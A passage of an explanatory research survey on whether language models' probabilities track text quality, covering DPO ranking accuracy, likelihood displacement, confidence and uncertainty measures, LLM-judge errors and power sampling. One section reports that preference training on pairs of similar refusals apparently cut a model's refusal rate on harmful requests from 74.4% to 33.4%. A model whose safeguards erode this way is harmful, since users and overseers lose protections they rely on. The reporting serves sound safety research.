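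When raters disagree, preference training can also make a text highly probable even though no individual rater would favour it. In one simulation, one rater liked short sentences and another liked long ones, and a model trained on their combined choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater's own model did.

### Why trained models often rank the worse answer higher

In practice, preference training falls well short of the ideal. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred answer in a pair a higher likelihood than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

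They also estimated how accurately four 7-billion-parameter models, including Llama 2 Chat and a DPO version of Zephyr, would rank pairs of answers in the AlpacaFarm dataset if training were perfect. In practice, ranking the answers by total log-likelihood was correct for 40–42% of pairs, worse than guessing, probably in part because people often prefer longer answers. Ranking by length-normalised likelihood was correct for 53–54%. With perfect training, the median estimates were 93–99% for total likelihood and 73–98% for length-normalised likelihood.

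These estimates come from the share s of raters who prefer y<sub>w</sub>. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, ideal training gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 75% of raters prefer an answer and β is 0.1, training multiplies its odds against the other answer by 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000. This equals a gain of about 11 nats in log odds, so even an ideal model would rank the pair wrongly if the starting model favoured the rejected answer by more than that. A preferred answer that is a dozen tokens longer could easily start that far behind. The estimates are uncertain when all raters agree, because the formula then gives an infinite ratio, and Chen and colleagues replaced the share of 1 with a slightly smaller number.

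DPO can reduce its loss a great deal without correcting a ranking. Suppose the starting log-likelihoods are -120 for the preferred answer and -100 for the rejected one, and training changes them to -118 and -106. The log-ratios are now +2 and -6, so the ratio favours the right answer, and with a β of 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.371. But the model still finds the rejected answer more likely by 12 nats. Chen and colleagues prove that if the starting model favours the rejected answer by c nats, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss reaches

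$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta c}\right)$$

In this example that is 0.127. If the starting gap were 50 nats, it would be 0.007.

Such corrections were rare in practice. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train the open model Pythia 2.8B on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it originally ranked wrongly.

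A model with low ranking accuracy can still write well. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the rate at which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline. Later, as the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while that rate fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that making the gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers too large can damage writing ability gained before preference training.

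### Is the ratio a better judge than the likelihood?

If the ratio reflects the preference, it should help rank answers. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this ratio with an ordinary reward model, which computes a score from a language model's internal representation of the text. They trained both kinds of model from the same six language models, using the same data and loss.

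The ordinary reward model usually ranked new answers more accurately than the ratio did, especially when the researchers had paraphrased or translated them. On maths and code, which were absent from the training data, the ratio did as well or better. The researchers argue that the ratio depends more on the exact tokens, so raising the reward of one answer may not raise the reward of another that says the same thing in different words, and may even lower it.

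They also showed that a model can recognise good answers without being able to write them. They trained Pythia 1B to distinguish valid from invalid routes through a network, where a valid route visits every point once and returns to the start. The ratio was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model could not produce a single valid route. If training raises an answer's probability from 10<sup>-12</sup> to 10<sup>-10</sup>, the log-ratio of the new probability to the old is high, at 4.6, yet the model will almost never write that answer.

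*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compares the probability ratio from a DPO version of Tulu 3 8B with an ordinary reward model built on the same underlying model. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then wrote prompts that each called for one of those styles. The ratio identified the better-suited answer in 55.4% of pairs, and the reward model did so in 62.7%. In the writing tasks, the figures were 56.0% and 62.4%. When choosing the best of four answers, the ratio was right 31.1% of the time and the reward model 39.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models defined the right answers, so the results may not carry over to people's preferences.

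### When preferred answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even if both answers become less probable. For example, if their log-likelihoods drop from -100 each to -110 for the preferred answer and -140 for the rejected one, the loss falls even though the model is now far less likely to write either.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the likelihood of preferred answers. They studied it in the simplest setting, a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs. The fall was harmless because much of the probability went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front.

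Other cases were harmful. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes", the opposite answer.

The cause is how the model represents tokens. It stores a vector for each one, and training shifts next-token probability toward tokens whose vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (-1, 1) for "No", (-2, 1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents how affirmative the word is. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), and the dot product of this difference with each word's vector is -1 for "No", -2 for "Never" and 2 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most because the subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common.

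With longer answers, displacement again depends on how similarly the model represents the preferred and rejected answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained models on answer pairs grouped by this similarity. The preferred answers became less likely when the two answers in each pair were very similar, and more likely when they were very different.

This can make a model less safe. The same researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop.

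Because of displacement, a trained model's likelihood for an answer people preferred is a poor measure of how well the model has learned their preference. Displacement doesn't necessarily make the model's writing worse, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues think it is often harmless in general instruction training.

### More likelihood does not always mean better answers

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) examined whether keeping preferred answers likely during training produces a better model. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods. At intervals during training, they measured the average log-likelihood per token that the model gave to preferred answers in held-out data. They also had the model answer 433 new prompts and used a reward model to estimate the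 chance that each answer would beat one from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The models did best when the likelihood of the preferred answers was neither very high nor very low. A quadratic curve fitted the results better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by about 24% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 26% for the larger one. Higher likelihood went with better recall of facts, while lower likelihood went with more varied writing. Shi and colleagues think the variety helped the models with unfamiliar prompts, but that too much of it led them to choose unsuitable words.

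This pattern resembles the likelihood trap, but the two involve different comparisons. The likelihood trap concerns which texts people rate highly, whereas Shi and colleagues compared versions of a model by the likelihood each version gave to a fixed set of answers. A model can give those answers less probability and still write equally good ones of its own. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model's more likely answers are better than its less likely ones. It also relied on a reward model to judge quality.

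### Later attempts to repair the link

These three studies from 2024 used models that are now old, but researchers still treat displacement as an unsolved problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for training objectives that don't push the probabilities of both answers towards zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adjusts how strongly training pushes down a rejected answer, based on the pair's current probabilities. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) describes displacement as a critical issue and links it to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference.

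Another approach drops the starting model from the formula. SimPO, a variant of DPO from 2024, uses length-normalised likelihood itself as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens. Training with this reward directly teaches the model to give preferred answers a higher likelihood per token, much as BRIO's ranking loss does for summaries. If the two answers in the earlier example had the same length, this reward would still treat a preferred answer at -118 and a rejected one at -106 as an error, whereas DPO would already reward the change.

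Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, refined SimPO by training only on tokens whose probability is below the average for their answer. They had noticed that these tokens produce much larger training updates than predictable ones. This is partly arithmetic, since a token with a probability near 1 leaves little to correct, so it doesn't prove that improbable tokens matter more to people. But on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that rely on LLM judges, the method did better than training on every token. For those judges, at least, a small number of uncertain words may determine which answer is better.

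## Do other measures of confidence work better than sequence probability?

Preference training can change how a model's probabilities relate to quality. But even with perfect training, a model can look uncertain when several continuations are likely and all of them are good, because the probability is split among them.

Researchers have developed other confidence measures partly to avoid this. Several predict automatic quality scores for translation and summarisation better than sequence probability does. Far fewer studies have compared these measures with human judgments, and there is almost no evidence on stories and essays.

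### When several words are good

Suppose four next words are equally good and a model gives each a probability of 0.25, or a log-probability of -1.39. At another step, the model gives a poor word a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest over thousands of other words. The poor word's log-probability is -0.51, so it appears more certain than any of the four good words. If a model gives N equally good options equal probability, each gets at most 1/N, so its log-probability is at most -log N, however good the model is at the task.

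Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, found this pattern in OpenAI's speech model Whisper. When Whisper transcribed recordings, most of the tokens it wrote had a probability close to 1. When it translated speech into English, the probabilities were far more spread out, and human annotators usually found more than one valid token among the most probable. In one sentence about animals, Whisper split the probability among a comma, "like" and "such as", any of which would have been correct. Later in the sentence, it gave every token a low probability and wrote "raccoons" where the speaker had said "giraffes". The chosen token's probability was low both times, although only the second choice was a mistake.

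Their correction, BoostedProb, scores each token as follows:

1. Sort the probabilities at that step from highest to lowest.
2. Mark every sharp drop, where the difference between one probability and the next is more than 30% of the higher one and also more than 0.005.
3. Cut the list at the last sharp drop. The tokens above the cut form the dominant cluster.
4. If the token in the text belongs to the cluster, give it the cluster's total probability. Otherwise, give it its own probability.

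The score for the whole text is the average of its tokens' scores. In the example above, each of the four good words now scores 1, while the poor word stays at 0.6.

The cluster can include unlikely words because the cut comes at the last sharp drop. If the probabilities run 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.005, the last sharp drop comes after 0.03, so a word with a 3% chance scores 0.98. The rule for finding the cluster doesn't seem to matter much. In a test against human labels of good and bad words in translations, a cluster of all tokens above a fixed probability worked nearly as well.

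#### How much does the correction help?

Dinh and Niehues measured the correlation between each confidence score and output quality. This table averages their results by task:

| Task and quality measure | Raw probability | Entropy | BoostedProb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech translation, XCOMET | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Text translation, XCOMET | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Summarisation, BARTScore | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
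| Text translation, human ratings | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Across all 19 settings with automatic quality scores, including question answering, the average correlation was 0.083 for raw probability, 0.208 for entropy and 0.268 for BoostedProb.

Some of BoostedProb's gain over raw probability probably comes from removing the effect of length. In an earlier version of the paper, Dinh and Niehues define the baseline as the product of the token probabilities, and the published version repeats that version's baseline figures for speech translation. Entropy is a fairer comparison because they average it over tokens, and BoostedProb's advantage over it is small except in text translation with XCOMET.

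XCOMET compares a translation with a human reference. BARTScore is a likelihood, so the summarisation row mostly shows how closely one model's confidence agrees with another model's probabilities. Only the last row is based on human ratings. In that row, the scoring models had not written the translations, and a quality estimator trained on human ratings did much better, at 0.36.

BoostedProb did worse than raw probability for very weak models. The method boosts words in a dominant cluster even when none of them is right. In one example, the smallest Whisper model translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it." After "There we", the model favoured "are", "have" and "go", so BoostedProb boosted "have", which had nothing to do with the source.

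Dinh and Niehues (2026) return to the same problem in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*. A sigmoid scores each token separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 1 and several good words can all score highly.

### Agreement among samples

Another approach is to let the model answer several times and measure how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning:

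1. Sample several outputs for the same prompt.
2. Group the outputs that mean the same thing, usually with a separate model that judges whether one text implies another.
3. Add up the probability of the outputs in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If p(c) is the share of probability in group c, the result is

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

Suppose ten equally probable translations are all worded differently, but eight share one meaning and two share another. Their entropy is 2.30 if each counts as a separate output, but only 0.50 if they are grouped by meaning.

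Grouping answers by meaning helps with different wordings of one answer, but not with different good answers. Ten stories with ten different plots have a semantic entropy of 2.30 whether the stories are good or bad. Two faithful summaries that choose different facts also fall into separate groups. When a prompt has no single correct answer, semantic entropy therefore measures how varied the model's ideas are.

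Simpler methods average the similarity between pairs of outputs without grouping them, measuring similarity by shared words or with a model that compares their meanings. Like semantic entropy, these methods give one score to the whole set of samples, so they can flag a difficult prompt but can't rank the answers to it.

Another way to rank samples is to score each by its average similarity to the rest, much as ModeX and minimum Bayes risk decoding do. This assumes that correct outputs resemble the other samples more than incorrect ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* and report that it often held across eight datasets for question answering, summarisation and database queries. But they counted a summary as correct if it shared enough wording with a reference. A summary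 made of common phrases could resemble both the reference and the other samples without being the one readers prefer.

### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True) is the probability a model gives to the token "True" when it is shown its answer in a second prompt and asked whether that answer is true. Stated confidence is a number, such as 80%, that the model writes either with its answer or when asked afterwards.

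For a factual question, both estimate the chance that the answer is right. Their meaning is less clear for a summary or an essay. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work noting that a stated confidence of 80% could mean an 80% chance that the whole answer is correct, or certainty that the answer is 80% correct. A story can't be correct in either sense, so the number must reflect some standard that the prompt supplies or the model assumes. If the prompt asks whether the story is good, P(True) becomes the probability of a favourable verdict.

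### Results on translation and summarisation

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared about thirty confidence measures. Two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, translated French and German into English and summarised BBC articles from XSum. The comparison used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). As one discards the outputs with the lowest confidence, the average quality of the rest should rise. If A is the area under that curve,

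$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Like a pooled correlation, PRR compares outputs for different prompts.

For summaries, agreement among samples generally worked best, whether quality was measured by word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) or by AlignScore, which uses another model to compare the output with the reference. Most measures based on token probabilities did no better than chance. One exception, which compares a summary's probability with and without the article, was by far the best measure under ROUGE-L but not under AlignScore. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that a flaw in ROUGE-L explains the difference.

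For translation, the best confidence measure depended on how quality was measured. With COMET, simple probability scores worked best for Mistral, while a method that combines token probabilities with the similarity of samples worked best for Stable LM. With AlignScore, measures of agreement in meaning clearly worked best. This may be partly because AlignScore and the agreement measures both use models that judge how well one text supports another.

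Vashurin and colleagues also grouped outputs by length. These PRR figures use AlignScore and combine both models and all the tasks, including question answering:

| Length in characters | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Agreement in meaning | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | -0.05 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 | -0.23 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 | -0.16 |
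| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 | -0.03 |

Sequence probability worked well for very short answers, but agreement worked much better for longer ones. Length may not be the whole reason, because the longer outputs also came from different tasks. P(True) was no better than chance at any of these lengths. Both models were small and had no instruction training, so this is weak evidence about current assistants. The benchmark tested stated confidence only on question answering.

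Hsu and colleagues tested stated confidence on longer outputs, all written by Llama 3.2 11B. They trained a statistical model to predict quality from each confidence measure, then correlated its predictions with scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which had a reference answer in most cases. They also gave Llama 16 scored examples and asked it to predict the score directly.

| Task | Agreement in meaning | Confidence stated with answer | Confidence stated afterwards | Direct prediction |
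|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish translation | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Summaries: coherence | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Varied open-ended tasks | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Agreement did best, but these figures may be too high. Llama wrote three outputs per prompt, and all three shared one agreement score. The sizes of several training and test sets are not multiples of three, which suggests that outputs for the same prompt may have ended up in both. If so, the statistical model, a random forest, could have matched a test output to training outputs by their nearly unique agreement score and predicted its quality from theirs.

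### Ignorance or many good answers?

If a model's samples disagree, it may not know the answer, or it may know several. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates the two with 539 pairs of related questions. One question in each pair has a single correct answer, while the other accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The study tested 16 measures on five models, with GPT-5 deciding whether each answer was correct. These are average PRR scores:

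| Measure | One correct answer | Several correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.555 | 0.394 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 |

All 16 measures did worse on average when several answers were correct, although some improved slightly for two of the models. Accuracy was similar on questions with one correct answer and questions with several, so difficulty doesn't explain the drop. Semantic entropy got worse by about as much as sequence probability because the correct answers differed in meaning. Stated confidence had the largest average drop, though the drop was small for GPT-4.1 and severe for Llama 3.3 70B. Performance also declined in a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which covered only measures that don't need token probabilities.

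The models failed in the opposite way when a question lacked necessary information. They usually chose one interpretation and answered without asking for clarification, and their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Many writing requests leave out the audience or the tone, so a model may confidently write a draft for the wrong audience or in the wrong tone.

These questions still had answers that GPT-5 could mark right or wrong. Open-ended requests have far more acceptable answers, which differ in quality, so the problem may be worse for them. However, the study did not test translation, summarisation or creative writing.

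### How automatic verdicts distort the comparison

Nearly all these results depend on automatic verdicts. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that 91% used them. Only 23% of those papers checked the verdicts against human judgments.

Ilia and Aziz compared seven confidence measures on short factual questions, using both human and automatic judgments of whether each answer was correct. They scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one. For one model and question set, P(True) was the best measure when humans judged the answers, with an AUROC of 0.79. With the least accurate automatic judges, its average AUROC fell to 0.42, worse than guessing.

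Random errors alone would hurt the best measures most. If a share a of the answers marked correct are really wrong, a share b of those marked wrong are really correct, and the errors are unrelated to confidence, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If a and b are both 0.2, true values of 0.90 and 0.60 become 0.74 and 0.56. Such errors would not change the order of the measures unless a + b exceeded 1, but in the experiments the order often changed, even with fairly accurate judges. Chance may explain some of these changes, since each setting had only 100 questions, but Ilia and Aziz also found that judges' errors were related to the confidence scores.

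The same could happen with translations and summaries if a metric and a confidence measure both favour conventional wording.

### Does self-rating add information?

When humans judged the answers, self-ratings did better than the LM-Polygraph results suggest. P(True) or stated confidence was the best measure in six of the twelve combinations of model and question set that Ilia and Aziz tested. A model may be able to spot a factual error when it rereads an answer, even if it gave that answer a high probability.

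A model that rates its own open-ended text is acting as an LLM judge, so it may share the biases of other judges, including self-preference. If it overrates everything it writes by the same amount, the ranking of its own samples doesn't change, but the bias still affects how it compares its answer with another model's and whether it judges an answer good enough to send. A preference for long or predictable text can distort even the ranking of its own samples, because those differ in length and predictability.

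A self-rating adds information only if it predicts quality beyond what likelihood already predicts. Let r<sub>L</sub> and r<sub>S</sub> be the correlations of likelihood and self-rating with human preference, and ρ their correlation with each other. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation R with preference, where

$$R^2 = \frac{r_L^2 + r_S^2 - 2\rho\, r_L r_S}{1-\rho^2}$$

If sequence probability and the self-rating each correlate with preference at 0.4, and with each other at 0.2, their combination correlates with preference at 0.52. If they correlate with each other at 0.9, the combination reaches only 0.41, so the self-rating adds almost nothing. A judge that rewards text it finds predictable would increase the correlation between the two measures.

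None of these studies makes this calculation with human preferences for open-ended text. Dinh and Niehues asked two models to grade their own summaries. The grades correlated with BARTScore at 0.15 and 0.16, while BoostedProb correlated with it at 0.21 for both models. That test favours measures based on probability, because BARTScore is also based on probability.

Hsu and colleagues used human ratings in one test, but Llama was rating answers written by GPT-4, not its own. Predictions based on Llama's stated confidence had a typical error of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32–0.34 when Llama predicted the ratings directly. However, the confidence-based method was trained on 1,662 human ratings, while direct prediction used at most 16. Always guessing the average rating might also have done well, so the result doesn't show that Llama's confidence rose with quality.

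### Stories and essays

None of these studies compares sample agreement, P(True) or stated confidence with readers' choices between stories or essays. The closest evidence is Hsu and colleagues' result for varied open-ended tasks, where an LLM judge scored quality.

Agreement may not work as well for creative writing as it does for translation. Most of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from different models compared it to a river. If a single model's samples were as uniform, an agreement score would give the river metaphor the highest confidence. Readers who wanted a clear image might be satisfied with it, but those who wanted an original one might prefer an answer with a much lower score.

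## What happens when confidence is used to select answers or train a model?

A correlation between confidence and quality describes the answers a model ordinarily writes. If a developer uses confidence to choose among answers, or rewards the model for high confidence, users see different answers, and the correlation may not hold for those answers.

Suppose a model asked for a metaphor has one stock answer with a probability of 0.2, five good answers with 0.1 each and sixty weak answers with 0.005 each. Readers rate the stock answer 3 out of 10, the good ones 8 and the weak ones 2. Among ordinary samples, log-likelihood and rating have a correlation of 0.61, because the weak answers are so improbable. Now suppose a program draws several samples and keeps the most probable one:

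| Samples drawn | Average rating of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 3.1 |

With two samples, the program mostly avoids weak answers. With 16, there is a 97% chance that the samples include the stock answer, which the program always picks when it appears. The likelihood trap could produce the same reversal, because ordinary samples may rarely have the high likelihoods at which ratings fall, and a correlation over those samples would then barely reflect the decline.

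### Keeping the most self-certain answer

Kang and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with self-certainty on maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 64 answers to each problem, and the researchers picked one from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. When they chose by self-certainty, accuracy kept rising up to 64 answers. With the other measures, which included perplexity and entropy, accuracy levelled off or fell after 16. Perplexity tended to favour responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had repeated itself or stopped early. Self-certainty gave those responses low scores, and it hardly varied with response length.

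Even so, a majority vote did better. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the most self-certain of 64 answers was right 56.7% of the time, against 49.1% for a single answer and 63.4% for the most common one. Combining the two methods helped slightly. Kang and colleagues ranked the answers by self-certainty and gave the answer at rank r a vote of

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

where p sets how much the ranking counts. With five answers and a p of 1, an answer that appears only at rank 1 gets five votes and loses to one that appears at ranks 2 and 4, which gets six. The best setting for 64 answers reached 64.1%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, also found that agreement among a model's answers tracked correctness more closely than self-certainty did.

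Majority voting requires matching answers, so it can't choose among essays. Kang and colleagues present self-certainty as a solution for open-ended tasks, but they tested this on code generation. Correct programs can look too different for voting to work, but unit tests can still check each one. Self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models they tried, which is useful evidence about code. They didn't test whether people would prefer the most self-certain story or piece of advice.

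### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

A program can also favour probable text while the model is writing. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of every complete answer to a power γ above 1 and rescale:

$$\pi_\gamma(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^\gamma}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^\gamma}$$

This shifts probability toward answers that were already probable. Low-temperature sampling also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so separately for each next token, so it doesn't account for the tokens that follow.

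Suppose opening A has a single continuation, with a probability of 0.44 for the whole text, while opening B has two, with 0.28 each. B is the likelier opening, at 0.56. With a power of 2, low temperature compares 0.44² with 0.56² and chooses B 62% of the time. Power sampling compares 0.44² with 0.28² + 0.28² and chooses A 55% of the time. (Karan and Du give a similar example, but its probabilities add up to only 0.9.)

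*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) calculates the general size of this effect. Compared with low-temperature sampling, power sampling with power γ multiplies the odds of choosing an opening with m equally likely continuations over an opening with only one by m<sup>−(γ−1)</sup>. With ten continuations and a power of 4, the odds are a thousand times lower. In a maths problem, many possible continuations may be a sign that the model doesn't know how to proceed, but a promising first line of a story may also have many.

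Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution as follows:

1. The model writes a block of up to 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program accepts the new version y′ in place of the old version y with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)^\gamma\; s(y)}{\pi(y \mid x)^\gamma\; s(y')}\right)$$

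where s is the chance that the rewriting step would produce that version.

4. After several rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

With ten rewrites per block, Karan and Du estimate that a typical maths answer takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

#### What an LLM judge thought of the answers

Most of their tests have checkable answers, but one uses AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests for things like film reviews and recommendations. GPT-4-turbo compared each answer with one it had written itself. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length. The last column is for models trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems.

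| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.88 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.05 | 5.29 | 8.59 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 14.82 | 18.15 | 17.65 | 16.74 |

Power sampling beat ordinary sampling for all three models, though low temperature did slightly better than power sampling for Phi. Both methods favour probable text, but for Qwen2.5-7B low temperature did worse than ordinary sampling, so making text more probable does not reliably make this judge prefer it.

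The differences are also small. If each comparison were a plain win or loss, a rate of 8% over 805 requests would have a standard error of about one percentage point, and Qwen2.5-7B gained only 1.5 points. Karan and Du report answer lengths only for maths, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 600 tokens with ordinary sampling, 679 with power sampling and 671 after reinforcement learning. Readers therefore have to trust the length adjustment for AlpacaEval. No people judged the answers, and some of the gain may come from LLM judges' tendency to favour predictable text.

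#### When sharpening raises quality

Tomihari and Sato prove a simple rule for how sharpening affects any measure of quality q:

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\gamma}\big[q(x,y)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\gamma}\big(q(x,y),\ \log \pi(y \mid x)\big)$$

Raising the power slightly increases average quality if quality and log-likelihood have a positive covariance among answers to the same prompt. A pooled correlation doesn't show whether they do. The covariance must also be measured on the sharpened distribution, so its sign can change as the power grows. In the metaphor example, it is 2.6 for ordinary samples but -0.6 at a power of 2. The average rating is 5.2 for ordinary samples and 5.7 at a power of 2. It is already falling at that point, and it drops to 4.2 at a power of 4.

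To check the rule, Tomihari and Sato gave maths answers artificial rewards, some positively related to likelihood and others negatively. The gain from power sampling grew roughly in proportion to the covariance between reward and likelihood. They also tried power sampling on a network with random weights. Its outputs became more probable, but none of its answers was correct.

### Is the sharpened distribution worth aiming for?

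Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that power sampling works by searching for probable text rather than by sampling from π<sub>γ</sub>, as its inventors claimed. They ran Karan and Du's sampler for 400 steps and found that at high powers it accepted almost only rewrites that were more probable. They also examined Power-SMC, a faster method of power sampling that develops many partial answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. In one run, the 64 final answers had only six distinct beginnings among them.

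If so, simpler searches should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues compared several on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, using a power of 4. The last row shows a model they trained to match π<sub>γ</sub> much more closely than the samplers do.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
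| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N by mean log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N by total log-likelihood | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Trained to match π<sub>γ</sub> | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Best-of-N by mean log-probability matched Power-SMC on one model and trailed it by about three points on the other two. On GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, it was ahead on all three models, but by less than a point, or at most one or two questions. The paper's phrase "matches or exceeds" therefore slightly overstates the result. A variant that kept the four most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens came within about a point of Power-SMC on MATH500 for every model, but did worse than low-temperature sampling on GPQA.

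Tomihari and Sato also got better results with simple selection. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 71.4% of problems correctly with power sampling, and 75.6% when they kept the most probable of four low-temperature answers.

The collapse in the last row matters most for open-ended writing. When Talwar and colleagues trained the Qwen base model to match the sharpened distribution, its answers became far too short. If a model writes one non-answer once in a thousand tries, and otherwise writes one of a million equally likely full answers, raising the probabilities to a power of 2 makes the non-answer as likely as all the full answers together. A power of 4 makes it about a million times likelier than all of them together. The usual samplers avoid this collapse only because they don't reach the sharpened distribution they target.

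The instruction-trained Qwen model did not collapse, and matching π<sub>γ</sub> gave it the best results of any method, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. Phi, a weaker model, gained little over low-temperature sampling. Talwar and colleagues conclude that sharpening helps only when the starting model is already fairly good at the task. Gains can also vary by task for the same model. When Li and colleagues ran power sampling on Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.8% in maths and from 58.5% to 71.9% in programming, but fell from 34.3% to 28.8% on GPQA. Power sampling took about 42 times as long as ordinary sampling.

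All of this evidence comes from questions with right answers. The critique doesn't test whether best-of-N would match power sampling on AlpacaEval, or whether people would like the text either method produces. But the bias towards short text probably matters at least as much for essays, because an essay can be cut short in more ways than a maths solution and has no final number for a reader to check.

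### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Instead of searching for confident answers each time, developers can train the model to produce them. If the reward is the total log-likelihood under the starting model, and β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, Tomihari and Sato show that the ideal result is π<sub>γ</sub> with

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Preference training would produce this if raters cared only about how likely a text was. Talwar and colleagues used this kind of training to match π<sub>γ</sub>, so when the Qwen base model collapsed, it was also being trained on a confidence reward.

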